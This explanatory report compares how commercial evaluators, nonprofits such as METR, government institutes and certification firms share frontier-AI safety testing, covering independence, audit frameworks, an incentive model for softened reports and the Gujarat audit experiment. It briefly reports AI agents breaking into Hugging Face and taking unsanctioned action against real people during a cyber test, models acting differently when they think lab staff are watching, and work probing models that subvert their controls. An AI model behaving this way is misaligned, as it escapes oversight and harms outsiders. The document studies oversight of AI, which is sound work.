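# How for-profit evaluation firms and nonprofits divide the work of testing AI for safety

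## Who tests frontier AI systems, and what for-profit and nonprofit mean

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These frontier developers test their own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and outsiders test them too. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Outside testers now include companies that charge for the work, nonprofits funded mainly by donations, government institutes and, more recently, accounting and certification firms.

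In December 2026, six companies had to decide which kind of evaluator to hire and who should pay. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies to do the work or what independence requires, a gap that Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called critical. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would gain from rules favouring accredited firms, but the five commitments that Stan lists also contain no criteria for auditors'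 qualifications or independence.

The question became pressing over the summer, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and outside investigators had to work out what had happened. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify a slowdown in AI development. Within a week, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race to become the evaluator that both government and industry would accept.

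### Why developers need outside checks

A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result, because it wants to release a capable model before its competitors do and must also decide whether that model is too risky to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. The problem can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, because colleagues who share a goal and a deadline tend to talk each other out of doubts. A newcomer with different training may check things they did not.

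Developers have good reasons to keep much of the evidence about AI safety confidential. A full account of a model's safeguards would help people who want to break them, and training methods are trade secrets. A developer may also run a powerful model only for its own staff, and testing the public product won't show what that model does. Outsiders are therefore needed to examine the private material and give everyone else a credible account of what it shows.

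There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. The developers' own staff might have found the same problems, though. The paper also argues for auditing, and some of its contributors have an interest in it. Its lead author works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems.

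Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they know less than the companies. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 could use a model only as an ordinary customer does. More documents may not help much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people.

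### Evaluation, audit and assessment

An evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce published an evaluation of whether models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only the identity presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The study measured this behavior, which is worrying for people who test models for a living, but did not set out to determine whether a model that behaves this way is fit for release.

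An audit is a check by an outsider, against a stated standard or claim, that ends in a judgement. For instance, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and the nonprofit METR reviewed it and had to judge whether the evidence supported its claims. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", a scale of how much confidence an audit can justify. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels but can rule out serious deception by the company at the highest, which nobody yet knows how to do for a frontier developer.

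"Assessment" is a general term for evaluations, audits, and reviews of a developer's safety claims, which large projects often combine. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR ran evaluations on the models and considered the results alongside the companies' information and the public literature. It then wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants approved which confidential facts could appear in the public version. METR assessed each company as a whole, regardless of what it was releasing at the time.

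Other sources use these terms more loosely. Brundage and colleagues let "evaluation" cover the study of organisations as well as models, and they treat "verification", which means confirming a specific claim, as a separate activity. The White House accord, in Desai's summary, calls for outside "auditors or evaluators", apparently treating the two as interchangeable. Under the December statement, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", but monitoring is continuous and may never produce a judgement. A developer with a deadline could therefore commission a set of capability tests, with no standard and no verdict, and call the testers its auditor, while another could meet the same requirement by paying for a months-long examination of its whole safety organisation.

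### What independence means

A reviewer is independent when it has no interest, whether in money, access or personal ties, that could bias its findings. Money is the most familiar of these interests. Under a client-pays arrangement, the organisation under review chooses and pays its reviewer, which may lose the next contract if it displeases the client. Fees for other work can also create a conflict of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls and then reports favourably on them.

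An evaluator can refuse all fees and still depend on the developer for access. Nobody outside the developer can study an unreleased model without its permission, and a developer that dislikes one report can withhold permission for the next study. Access can also be worth money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for its evaluations, research and engineering.

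Personal ties are harder to avoid in a field this small. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, replied that Christiano joined after it ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to judge its models. Both replies are reasonable, but the tie remains. Placing evaluators inside a developer for months also creates new ties. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

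Brundage and colleagues add political influence to the list, which matters most for government testers. Their proposed safeguards include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

### Ordinary companies, public benefit corporations and nonprofits

An evaluator's legal form determines who may take its profits and whose interests its directors must serve, but it determines less than people often assume. The rules below are American, and other countries' rules differ in detail.

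An ordinary for-profit company may pay its profits to its owners, who may sell their shares. Its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but courts give them wide discretion to decide what serves those interests, and directors of a testing firm may well decide that a reputation for honesty is its best asset. This legal form neither requires a firm to publish unwelcome results nor forbids it from doing so. Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, is a company of this kind.

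A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company. Its charter names a public purpose, and its directors must weigh that purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, they must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. A PBC's directors can therefore turn down a lucrative client, or publish a report that loses them one, and defend the decision as part of their duty. But they are only required to balance these interests, not to put the mission first. Enforcement is also weak. In a private Delaware PBC, only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. The company must report to its shareholders on its public purpose every two years, but the statute does not require it to publish the report or have an outsider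 check it.

Apollo Research, a commercial evaluator, became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2026 to achieve its mission, according to *About Apollo*. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also PBCs, so an evaluator and the company it tests can have the same legal form.

Any for-profit evaluator can also be sold. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. A PBC's directors would have to weigh its public purpose before accepting such an offer, but they could accept it.

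A nonprofit is defined by a ban on distributing profits, and it has no owners to receive them. An American charity may take in more than it spends, but it must put the surplus towards its purpose, and if it closes, whatever is left must go to a charitable or public use. The usual economic argument for the ban is that when buyers cannot easily judge the quality of a service, owners who can keep the savings have more reason to skimp on it than managers with no claim on the surplus. American charities must also file a yearly return that shows their income and what they pay their senior staff. The return is open to the public, though the public copy usually leaves out donors' names.

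The ban does not stop a nonprofit from selling things. METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and Transluce offers a software product, Docent, for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. A nonprofit may also pay good salaries. It may even charge the developer whose model it is testing, but then it has the same client-pays problem as a company. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees as a matter of its own policy, not because the law requires it. Donors can have their own views about AI, and a nonprofit that depends on a few of them has a reason to keep them content.

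### The main types of checker

The table shows the types as of December 2026. The income column gives the usual pattern for each type, because private companies seldom publish accounts.

| Type | Example | Main income | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | OpenAI's staff, who test models under its Preparedness Framework | The developer's own budget | Internal test results, with a public summary when a model comes out |
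| Commercial evaluator | Apollo Research, a PBC | Client fees, software sales and investors' capital | Test reports for developers, some of them public; monitoring software |
| Nonprofit evaluator | METR | Donations | Public research and risk reports; private reports to developers |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Public funds | Tests before release; published research |
| Accounting or certification firm | Schellman | Fees from the organisation under review | An opinion or certificate against a published standard |

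The table includes the developer's own team because the other four mostly add to its work. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the tests it runs under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks.

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees or donations. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless doubt that governments could do most of the testing, because they struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as the models change. In their proposal, governments would instead set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent work. Some governments already fund other testers. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is listed among METR's funders.

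Accounting and certification firms come to AI from auditing companies' accounts, cybersecurity and privacy. Desai points to a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which insures and certifies AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, the accountants' standard review of how a service provider protects its customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

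Companies and nonprofits also work on the same projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names two companies, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, and it will publish two reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

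## The tasks inside a safety assessment and who is suited to each

OpenAI could split its embedded assessments between companies and nonprofits because a safety assessment involves several jobs, and few organisations are good at all of them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how other risky industries divide these jobs between government and private auditors, and uses the findings to suggest a division for AI.

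### The steps of an audit and what it examines

Stein and colleagues use "audit" to include evaluations, and they divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. For a benchmark, which gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers, developing the test means choosing or writing the tasks and turning them into working software. Collecting the evidence means connecting the model to that software, which can take a lot of engineering, and recording the results. Judging the evidence means deciding what the scores imply, whether to run more tests and what the company should fix.

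An auditor can examine a company's governance, its security or its models. A governance audit covers how the company manages risk, such as who signs off on a release and what staff do after an incident. The auditor mostly reads documents and interviews people. A security audit checks whether outsiders could steal the company's models or data. Model audits vary the most, and benchmarks are the simplest kind. In adversarial tests, experts try to make the model do something it shouldn't. They may have an ordinary user's access ("black-box"), a view of the model's internal workings ("white-box") or something in between ("grey-box"). Studies of systemic impact examine what happens when people use the model.

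These jobs differ greatly in size. Stein and colleagues asked eleven people at AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much labour each would take within a few years if the risks proved serious. The respondents estimated that a set of automated benchmarks would need one to three people for a week, and that expert adversarial testing would need ten to a hundred people for a month. These guesses from early 2024 are too rough to use as a budget, but the gap is wide enough that a small organisation could run the benchmarks alone and would struggle to staff the adversarial work.

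### Nine regimes and what makes an audit critical

Stein and colleagues compared eight American auditing regimes with the EU's regime for large online platforms. Three of the American regimes cover cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, defence contractors and electricity grid operators. Another three cover the approval of aircraft, medical software and radio devices. The last two cover companies' annual accounts and the rating of securities.

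An audit is critical, in the paper's sense, when the risks are poorly understood, when a failure would hurt outsiders, when checking the company's claims is expensive, and when the auditor handles information that would be dangerous if misused. Under these conditions a bad audit does more damage and is harder to notice, so independence is worth paying for. The comparison also covered how rare the auditors' skills are, how closely the public is watching, and how concentrated the market is. Concentration matters because a government office can inspect six companies itself but not every maker of radio equipment.

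The researchers rated each factor low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3) using whatever proxies they could find, such as salaries as a measure of rare skills and government secrecy rules as a measure of how sensitive the information is. They separately ranked the regimes by how much of the auditing a public body does. Each score below is the average across all the factors.

| Rank by public involvement | Regime | Steps in which a public body takes part | Average score |
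|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | All three | 2.66 |
| 2 | Aircraft | All three | 2.43 |
| 3 | Medical software | All three | 2.29 |
| 4 | Large online platforms (EU) | All three | 2.00 |
| 5 | Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Two of the three | 1.86 |
| 6 | Cybersecurity of the power grid | Developing the rules | 1.86 |
| 7 | Radio devices | Developing the rules | 1.43 |
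| 8 | Company accounts | Developing the rules | 1.43 |
| 9 | Rating of securities | Developing the rules | 1.50 |

The two orderings match closely, but they cover only nine cases, the same researchers scored both sides, and some of the proxy measures are odd. For example, the rating for harm from medical software comes from an entry on accidents with dangerous goods in the UK's national risk register. The paper also attributes private auditing of radio devices partly to the low sensitivity of the information, but its appendix rates that information as highly sensitive. The broad contrast between nuclear plants and company accounts would probably hold up under better measurement, though the difference between 2.29 and 2.43 might not.

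### Four types of auditor and a three-step rule

Stein and colleagues sort auditors mainly by who chooses them. A public body doesn't need the company's money, can insist on access and can handle classified material, but it hires slowly, and its staff may hope to work for the industry later. A private auditor appointed by the government brings in specialists the government lacks, but the appointment adds bureaucracy, and the auditor may have other business with the company. The market for auditors chosen by the company can grow quickly, but those auditors want to be hired again. Internal auditors know the product best and can see most of the evidence, but they share their employer's wish to release it. The paper calls these idealised types, and real auditors can be better or worse.

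The rule for choosing among them has three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor whom the government appoints. The company may pick its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the testing procedure is standard.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. Where there are many audits to do and little sensitive information involved, private firms have the advantage.
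3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

Stein and colleagues could not settle how critical advanced AI is. Their score for it ranges from 1.7, a little above securities, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. They therefore advise that, if policymakers accept that the risks may be severe, public bodies should take a direct part in model tests that bear on national security, need white-box or grey-box access and involve sensitive information. The team could include government officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Private auditors could do governance audits, most security audits and black-box benchmarks, while a public body accredits them and penalises poor work. All of these groups might help develop the tests.

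The paper's advice on security audits is a little awkward. It describes these audits as sensitive because AI is important to national security, and a report on how to steal a frontier model would be valuable to a hostile state. The paper makes an exception for "certain kinds of security audits" without saying which.

Direct involvement would also require many more officials. The US aviation regulator has about 1,800 people on comparable work, and the medical device regulator has about 1,200. Scaling those numbers by revenue to the American AI industry, which had revenue of $25 billion in 2024, gives 600–900 people based on aviation and 100–200 based on medical devices. The researchers call this method simplistic because revenue may have little to do with how many audits an industry needs.

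Brundage and colleagues would leave more of the work to private auditors. They doubt governments' capacity and argue that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution, though they think it could become just for show without public rules and enforcement. The two papers agree about most of the work but disagree about the most sensitive model tests. Stein and colleagues have the better case where a test draws on classified knowledge. For other tests, private auditors whom the government appoints could address much of both concerns, since the developer wouldn't choose its auditor and the government wouldn't run the tests itself.

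### What the framework leaves out, including nonprofits

The nine case studies describe who audits whom but don't measure whether the audits prevent accidents. Stein and colleagues assume, following a theory from institutional economics, that a regime works when the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions of the industry. If that assumption is wrong, a close match between criticality and government involvement shows how governments tend to behave but is little evidence that they should behave that way.

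The framework also has no separate category for civil society or academic auditors. A footnote suggests grouping them with government-appointed auditors and says the results would be similar. That seems too quick, because a group like METR has some of an appointed auditor's financial independence but no legal mandate to demand evidence.

Nonprofits could fill several roles. A government could appoint one, which would give it access that it cannot demand today. A developer could hire one, but this would create a conflict of interest because the developer would be paying for its own assessment. A nonprofit can also use public evidence to assess companies that never invited it, which developers seem unlikely to pay for.

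Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the website AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as examples of such uninvited work. He says the main difficulty is rating companies that disclose little. AI Lab Watch at first marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little, which made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. A more generous rule would give a company with unusually poor security a reason not to disclose it.

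Financial independence won't help an evaluator that cannot run its own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. It distinguished authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it. Evaluators that had authority only over the design were at most partly independent. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and phishing for one joint test, but there is no record of it running a model.

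This result follows partly from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their treatment of money is still useful for understanding nonprofits. They treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls while the funding lasts, and free credits from a technology provider as a resource the evaluator only partly controls. By that standard, METR's donations give it more independence than its free use of developers' models does.

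### Who should build the tests, and what outsiders are for

The memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four approaches to developing evaluations. Three of its authors also worked on the study of the nine regimes, so the memo extends that framework more than it independently supports it.

A government institute can build a test in-house, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of developers, but is expensive and doesn't strengthen outside evaluators. It can also hire experts to build the test jointly, which requires more coordination. Governments, foundations or AI companies can fund third parties to work on their own, which allows experimentation and lets several groups check each other's results, but gives the funder less control over quality. Developers can also build the tests themselves, since they have the expertise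 and the models, but they have an interest in a flattering result.

Thurnherr and colleagues then offer criteria for choosing who should build a test. Four concern the risk: what subject expertise the test needs, whether it draws on classified information, how urgent it is, and how much it matters that the builder wants to prevent the harm. Four concern the method: how much access to the model the builder needs, what the work costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else could verify that the test works. (The memo announces nine criteria but describes only these eight.) The memo uses the criteria first to identify who can build the test, then to choose among those candidates based on who would be quickest and who is independent enough for a risk of that size.

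A developer's conflict of interest matters less if a public body could tell that the developer's test was bad. One of the memo's examples is a test of whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Building it may need classified information and extensive access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues would have government build it. Another test would measure how much a model helps people towards such a weapon using unclassified information. They would fund several third parties to work on this one, and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify.

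Developers themselves tend to start from what they need outsiders for. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of frontier developers, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outsiders three functions:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun its tests, review their design, or examine whether the evidence supports the conclusion about safety.
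- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claims by other methods, which the assessor chooses, or attacking the model's safeguards as a criminal might.
- **Supplementation** adds expertise or extra hands to the developer's own assessment.

In a robustness assessment, the outsider develops a test and collects new evidence. Confirmation mostly involves judging existing evidence, though the outsider may also rerun tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that rerunning a test may reveal mistakes in the original software, or scores that shift when someone slightly rewords a prompt. Doing this properly requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. A document review requires less, but from it the outsider learns how the safeguards are meant to work and little about how they behave under attack.

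Supplementation leaves the judgement with the developer. A biosecurity specialist who writes test questions for a developer's team may greatly improve the assessment, but if the company buys only this service, no outsider has checked its conclusions. The typology also reflects the developers' point of view. In the Forum's account, developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and give them only the minimum information necessary.

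Buck distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence, which is roughly the difference between collecting evidence and judging it. METR's tests of dangerous capabilities are an example of the first, its review of Anthropic's sabotage report is an example of the second, and its Frontier Risk Report involved both. Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both, because the skills seem so different. People who are good at breaking into a company's computers have no particular reason to work for the group that assesses the company's overall risk. He also expects developers to supply most of the facts themselves. If so, much of an outside analyst's job will be deciding how far to trust the developer's data.

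Separation has a drawback, though. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. An analyst in another organisation would need the full records, including failed attempts, and probably some long conversations with the people who ran the test.

### How rarely audits use an independent outsider

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits of how AI systems fit together with other software, organisations and users. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues suggest that audits may rely on insiders because they already have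 access to the necessary data and technical details.

These figures are weak evidence about frontier developers in 2026, because the searches ended in November 2024, about two thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one, and fewer than a third deal with general-purpose, generative or similar systems. But the review exposes a gap in Stein and colleagues' framework, which leaves out audits of products. A model might pass every test when tested alone and still cause harm in a hospital whose software gives it incomplete records. The developer may never see those records, while the hospital that holds them may know almost nothing about the model.

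### An example: can a model help with cyberattacks?

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would make serious cyberattacks easier, and whether its developer is handling that risk properly. The ideas above suggest dividing the work as follows.

| Task | Suitable actor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the feared attack and set a threshold | Public body, with developers and security experts | The company shouldn't set its own pass mark, but its expertise is useful |
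| Build tests from unclassified material | Nonprofits and commercial evaluators with public grants | Many people have the skills, and several groups can check each other |
| Build tests from classified material | Public body | It has the security clearances |
| Test the unreleased model with safeguards off | Public body, or experts it appoints | The model and the results are both sensitive |
| Attack the safeguards | Several commercial and nonprofit teams | Different attackers find different holes |
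| Repeat standard tests on each new version | Commercial evaluator under public oversight | The work is frequent and routine |
| Judge whether the model crosses the threshold | Public body, or a nonprofit that takes no fees from the developer | A wrong answer could hurt many outsiders |
| Check the developer's security and procedures | Accredited accounting or certification firm | Established methods exist |

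The work starts with describing the threat. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), this means specifying the attacker and the target, listing the steps of the attack, and finding where attackers usually get stuck. Testers can then check whether the model helps at those points. Developers have largely come to share two worries: that a model might enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it might carry out an entire attack by itself.

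The developers' thresholds still differ. Amazon's threshold is about a moderately skilled attacker who gets "material uplift" in finding and exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities, while one of Meta's is about the automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice. Nobody has agreed on how much help counts as "material" or "significant". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems that lack scientific consensus from those where people agree on the answer but fail to act on it. Defining "significant" seems to be the first kind of problem, which a more independent auditor won't solve. That is a reason for a public body to choose the threshold openly, after hearing from the developers.

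The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, illustrates the next steps with tests of an Anthropic model. Some were short puzzles in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles; no model had solved any a year earlier. The institute also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model must attack in a long series of steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

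Safety testing suits a public body when the testers handle a powerful model and produce results that could interest attackers. Such testing also needs careful containment. The AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a July 2026 cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Official status doesn't make a tester competent at containment, so any accreditation scheme should examine that skill in both public and private testers.

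The April results were also soon out of date. The AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range that the earlier version had not solved. Someone therefore has to repeat the tests even when the developer hasn't announced a new model. Once the tests are stable and no longer sensitive, a commercial evaluator could run them under public supervision, freeing the government's specialists to build harder tests.

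Whoever judges the results has to consider the test conditions as well as the scores. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The results therefore couldn't show whether a model crosses a threshold like Meta's, which concerns a well-protected network. A judge would have to ask for a harder test or accept the uncertainty and decide cautiously.

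In this case the institute built the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It knew the weaknesses of its own ranges and described them plainly, which is an advantage of having one group do all three tasks. But people who spend months building a test may overrate what it measures. For a decision as important as a release, it would be worth having a separate group read the full records. A nonprofit such as METR could do that if it had access.

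An accredited firm could check the developer's own conduct, including who approved the release, whether the promised safeguards were running, and how well the company protects the model from theft. It could establish whether the developer followed its own policy, but judging whether that policy is strict enough takes knowledge of cyberattacks that an ordinary auditor may not have.

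## How payment affects what an evaluator reports

Reserving the most important judgements for an evaluator that takes no fees from the developer makes sense only if fees change what evaluators report. Good evidence on whether they do comes from pollution audits, factory inspections and car testing, so applying it to AI requires some care.

### Why a buyer might trust a nonprofit

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann made the best-known economic argument for nonprofits in a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. It concerns buyers who cannot tell whether a service is good. For example, someone who pays for a relative's place in a nursing home may never learn how the staff behave once visitors have left. A contract offers this buyer little protection, because a promise of quality is unenforceable if nobody can check it. Hansmann called this contract failure. It gives the buyer a reason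 to prefer a nonprofit, whose managers can't keep the money they save by lowering quality. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* still calls this the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) gives colleges as another example.

The theory partly fits AI evaluation, since hardly anyone can check an evaluator's work on a confidential model, but it also assumes that the buyer wants good work. A developer may well want that when it plans to use the results to fix its own model. When the report will go to a regulator or the public, the developer may prefer a gentler test, and the people who need an accurate report aren't the ones paying for it. A ban on distributing profits makes managers less inclined to cheat the buyer, but it does much less to stop them from pleasing the buyer in ways that harm everyone else.

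The theory of contract failure fits better when donors pay. A foundation that funds safety evaluations buys reports on other people's behalf, can't easily judge their quality, and has no model of its own to protect. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. Hansmann, replying to a critic, also stressed that contract failure is much weaker for the services that nonprofits typically provide for fees than for those funded by donations. The theory therefore offers little support for nonprofit evaluators that charge developers.

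*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) rejects that theory altogether. It argues that nonprofit managers can also gain from poor work, because it saves them effort even if they can't keep the money saved. It also argues that buyers who can compare prices but not quality will push the price down until no provider can afford to do the job well. And because careless providers can set up nonprofits as easily as careful ones, buyers learn little from the nonprofit label. This seems too pessimistic for AI safety, where many people took up the work because they worry about the technology. But the point about prices is a good one, and something similar happened in the pollution audits described below.

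### When softening a report pays

Suppose an evaluator finds something that the developer won't like. It could soften the report by leaving out a result, choosing milder words, or giving the developer the benefit of the doubt. In purely financial terms, the evaluator gains by softening the report when

V > qL

where V is the business it expects to lose by reporting the finding in full, q is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and L is what the evaluator loses if that happens.

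Suppose the developer's contract earns the evaluator a margin of $2 million a year and should last another five years, and a frank report carries a 40% chance of losing it. Ignoring interest, V is 0.4 × 5 × $2 million, or $4 million. If exposure would cost the evaluator $30 million, softening the report is profitable whenever q, the chance of exposure, is below 4/30, or about 13%. Nobody knows q for AI evaluations, but it could plausibly be below 13%, because much of the evidence is confidential and a second team rarely gets to repeat the work.

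The number of clients matters a lot here, because much of what an evaluator loses by exposure is its other business. Suppose exposure drives away every client except the one that benefited, and each is worth $10 million over five years:

| Other clients | Loss if exposed (L) | Softening pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 40% |
| 3 | $30 million | 13% |
| 12 | $120 million | 3% |

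An accounting firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to keep one. An evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, so its reputation protects the public less. Work for insurers or governments, who want accurate reports, would raise L. A shortage of good evaluators also helps by lowering V, because a developer that drops one may struggle to replace it.

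The same inequality applies to an unpaid nonprofit, except that it risks losing access instead of revenue. METR takes no money from AI companies, but a developer could still refuse it access to the next model. Suppose five years of access would let a nonprofit do research that its donors value at $10 million, and a frank report has a 40% chance of ending that access. V is again $4 million, and if L is $30 million, the threshold is again 13%. L may well be higher for a nonprofit, because one that shades its reports has little else to offer its donors. If L is $60 million, the threshold falls to about 7%.

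A sense of mission can make an evaluator more tempted to soften its findings. Staff who believe that their access to a model protects the public could persuade themselves that toning down one paragraph is justified if it preserves that access. Donors can also create the opposite pressure. If a nonprofit's main funders expect alarming results, it could lose a grant by reporting that a model looks safe.

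Few evaluators would make this calculation, and many would report honestly whatever the result. It also leaves out the possibility that an evaluator softens a report without meaning to, after coming to share the client's view. An evaluator who believes a lenient report is accurate won't worry much about being exposed.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that payment matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

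The system already had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical plant, so auditors were apparently skipping measurements.

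The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
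- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

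Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted particulates at 75% to 100% of the legal limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

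Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly for plants that neither chose nor paid them. Better firms joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement. This result casts doubt on trying to solve the problem by picking evaluators of good character or the right legal form.

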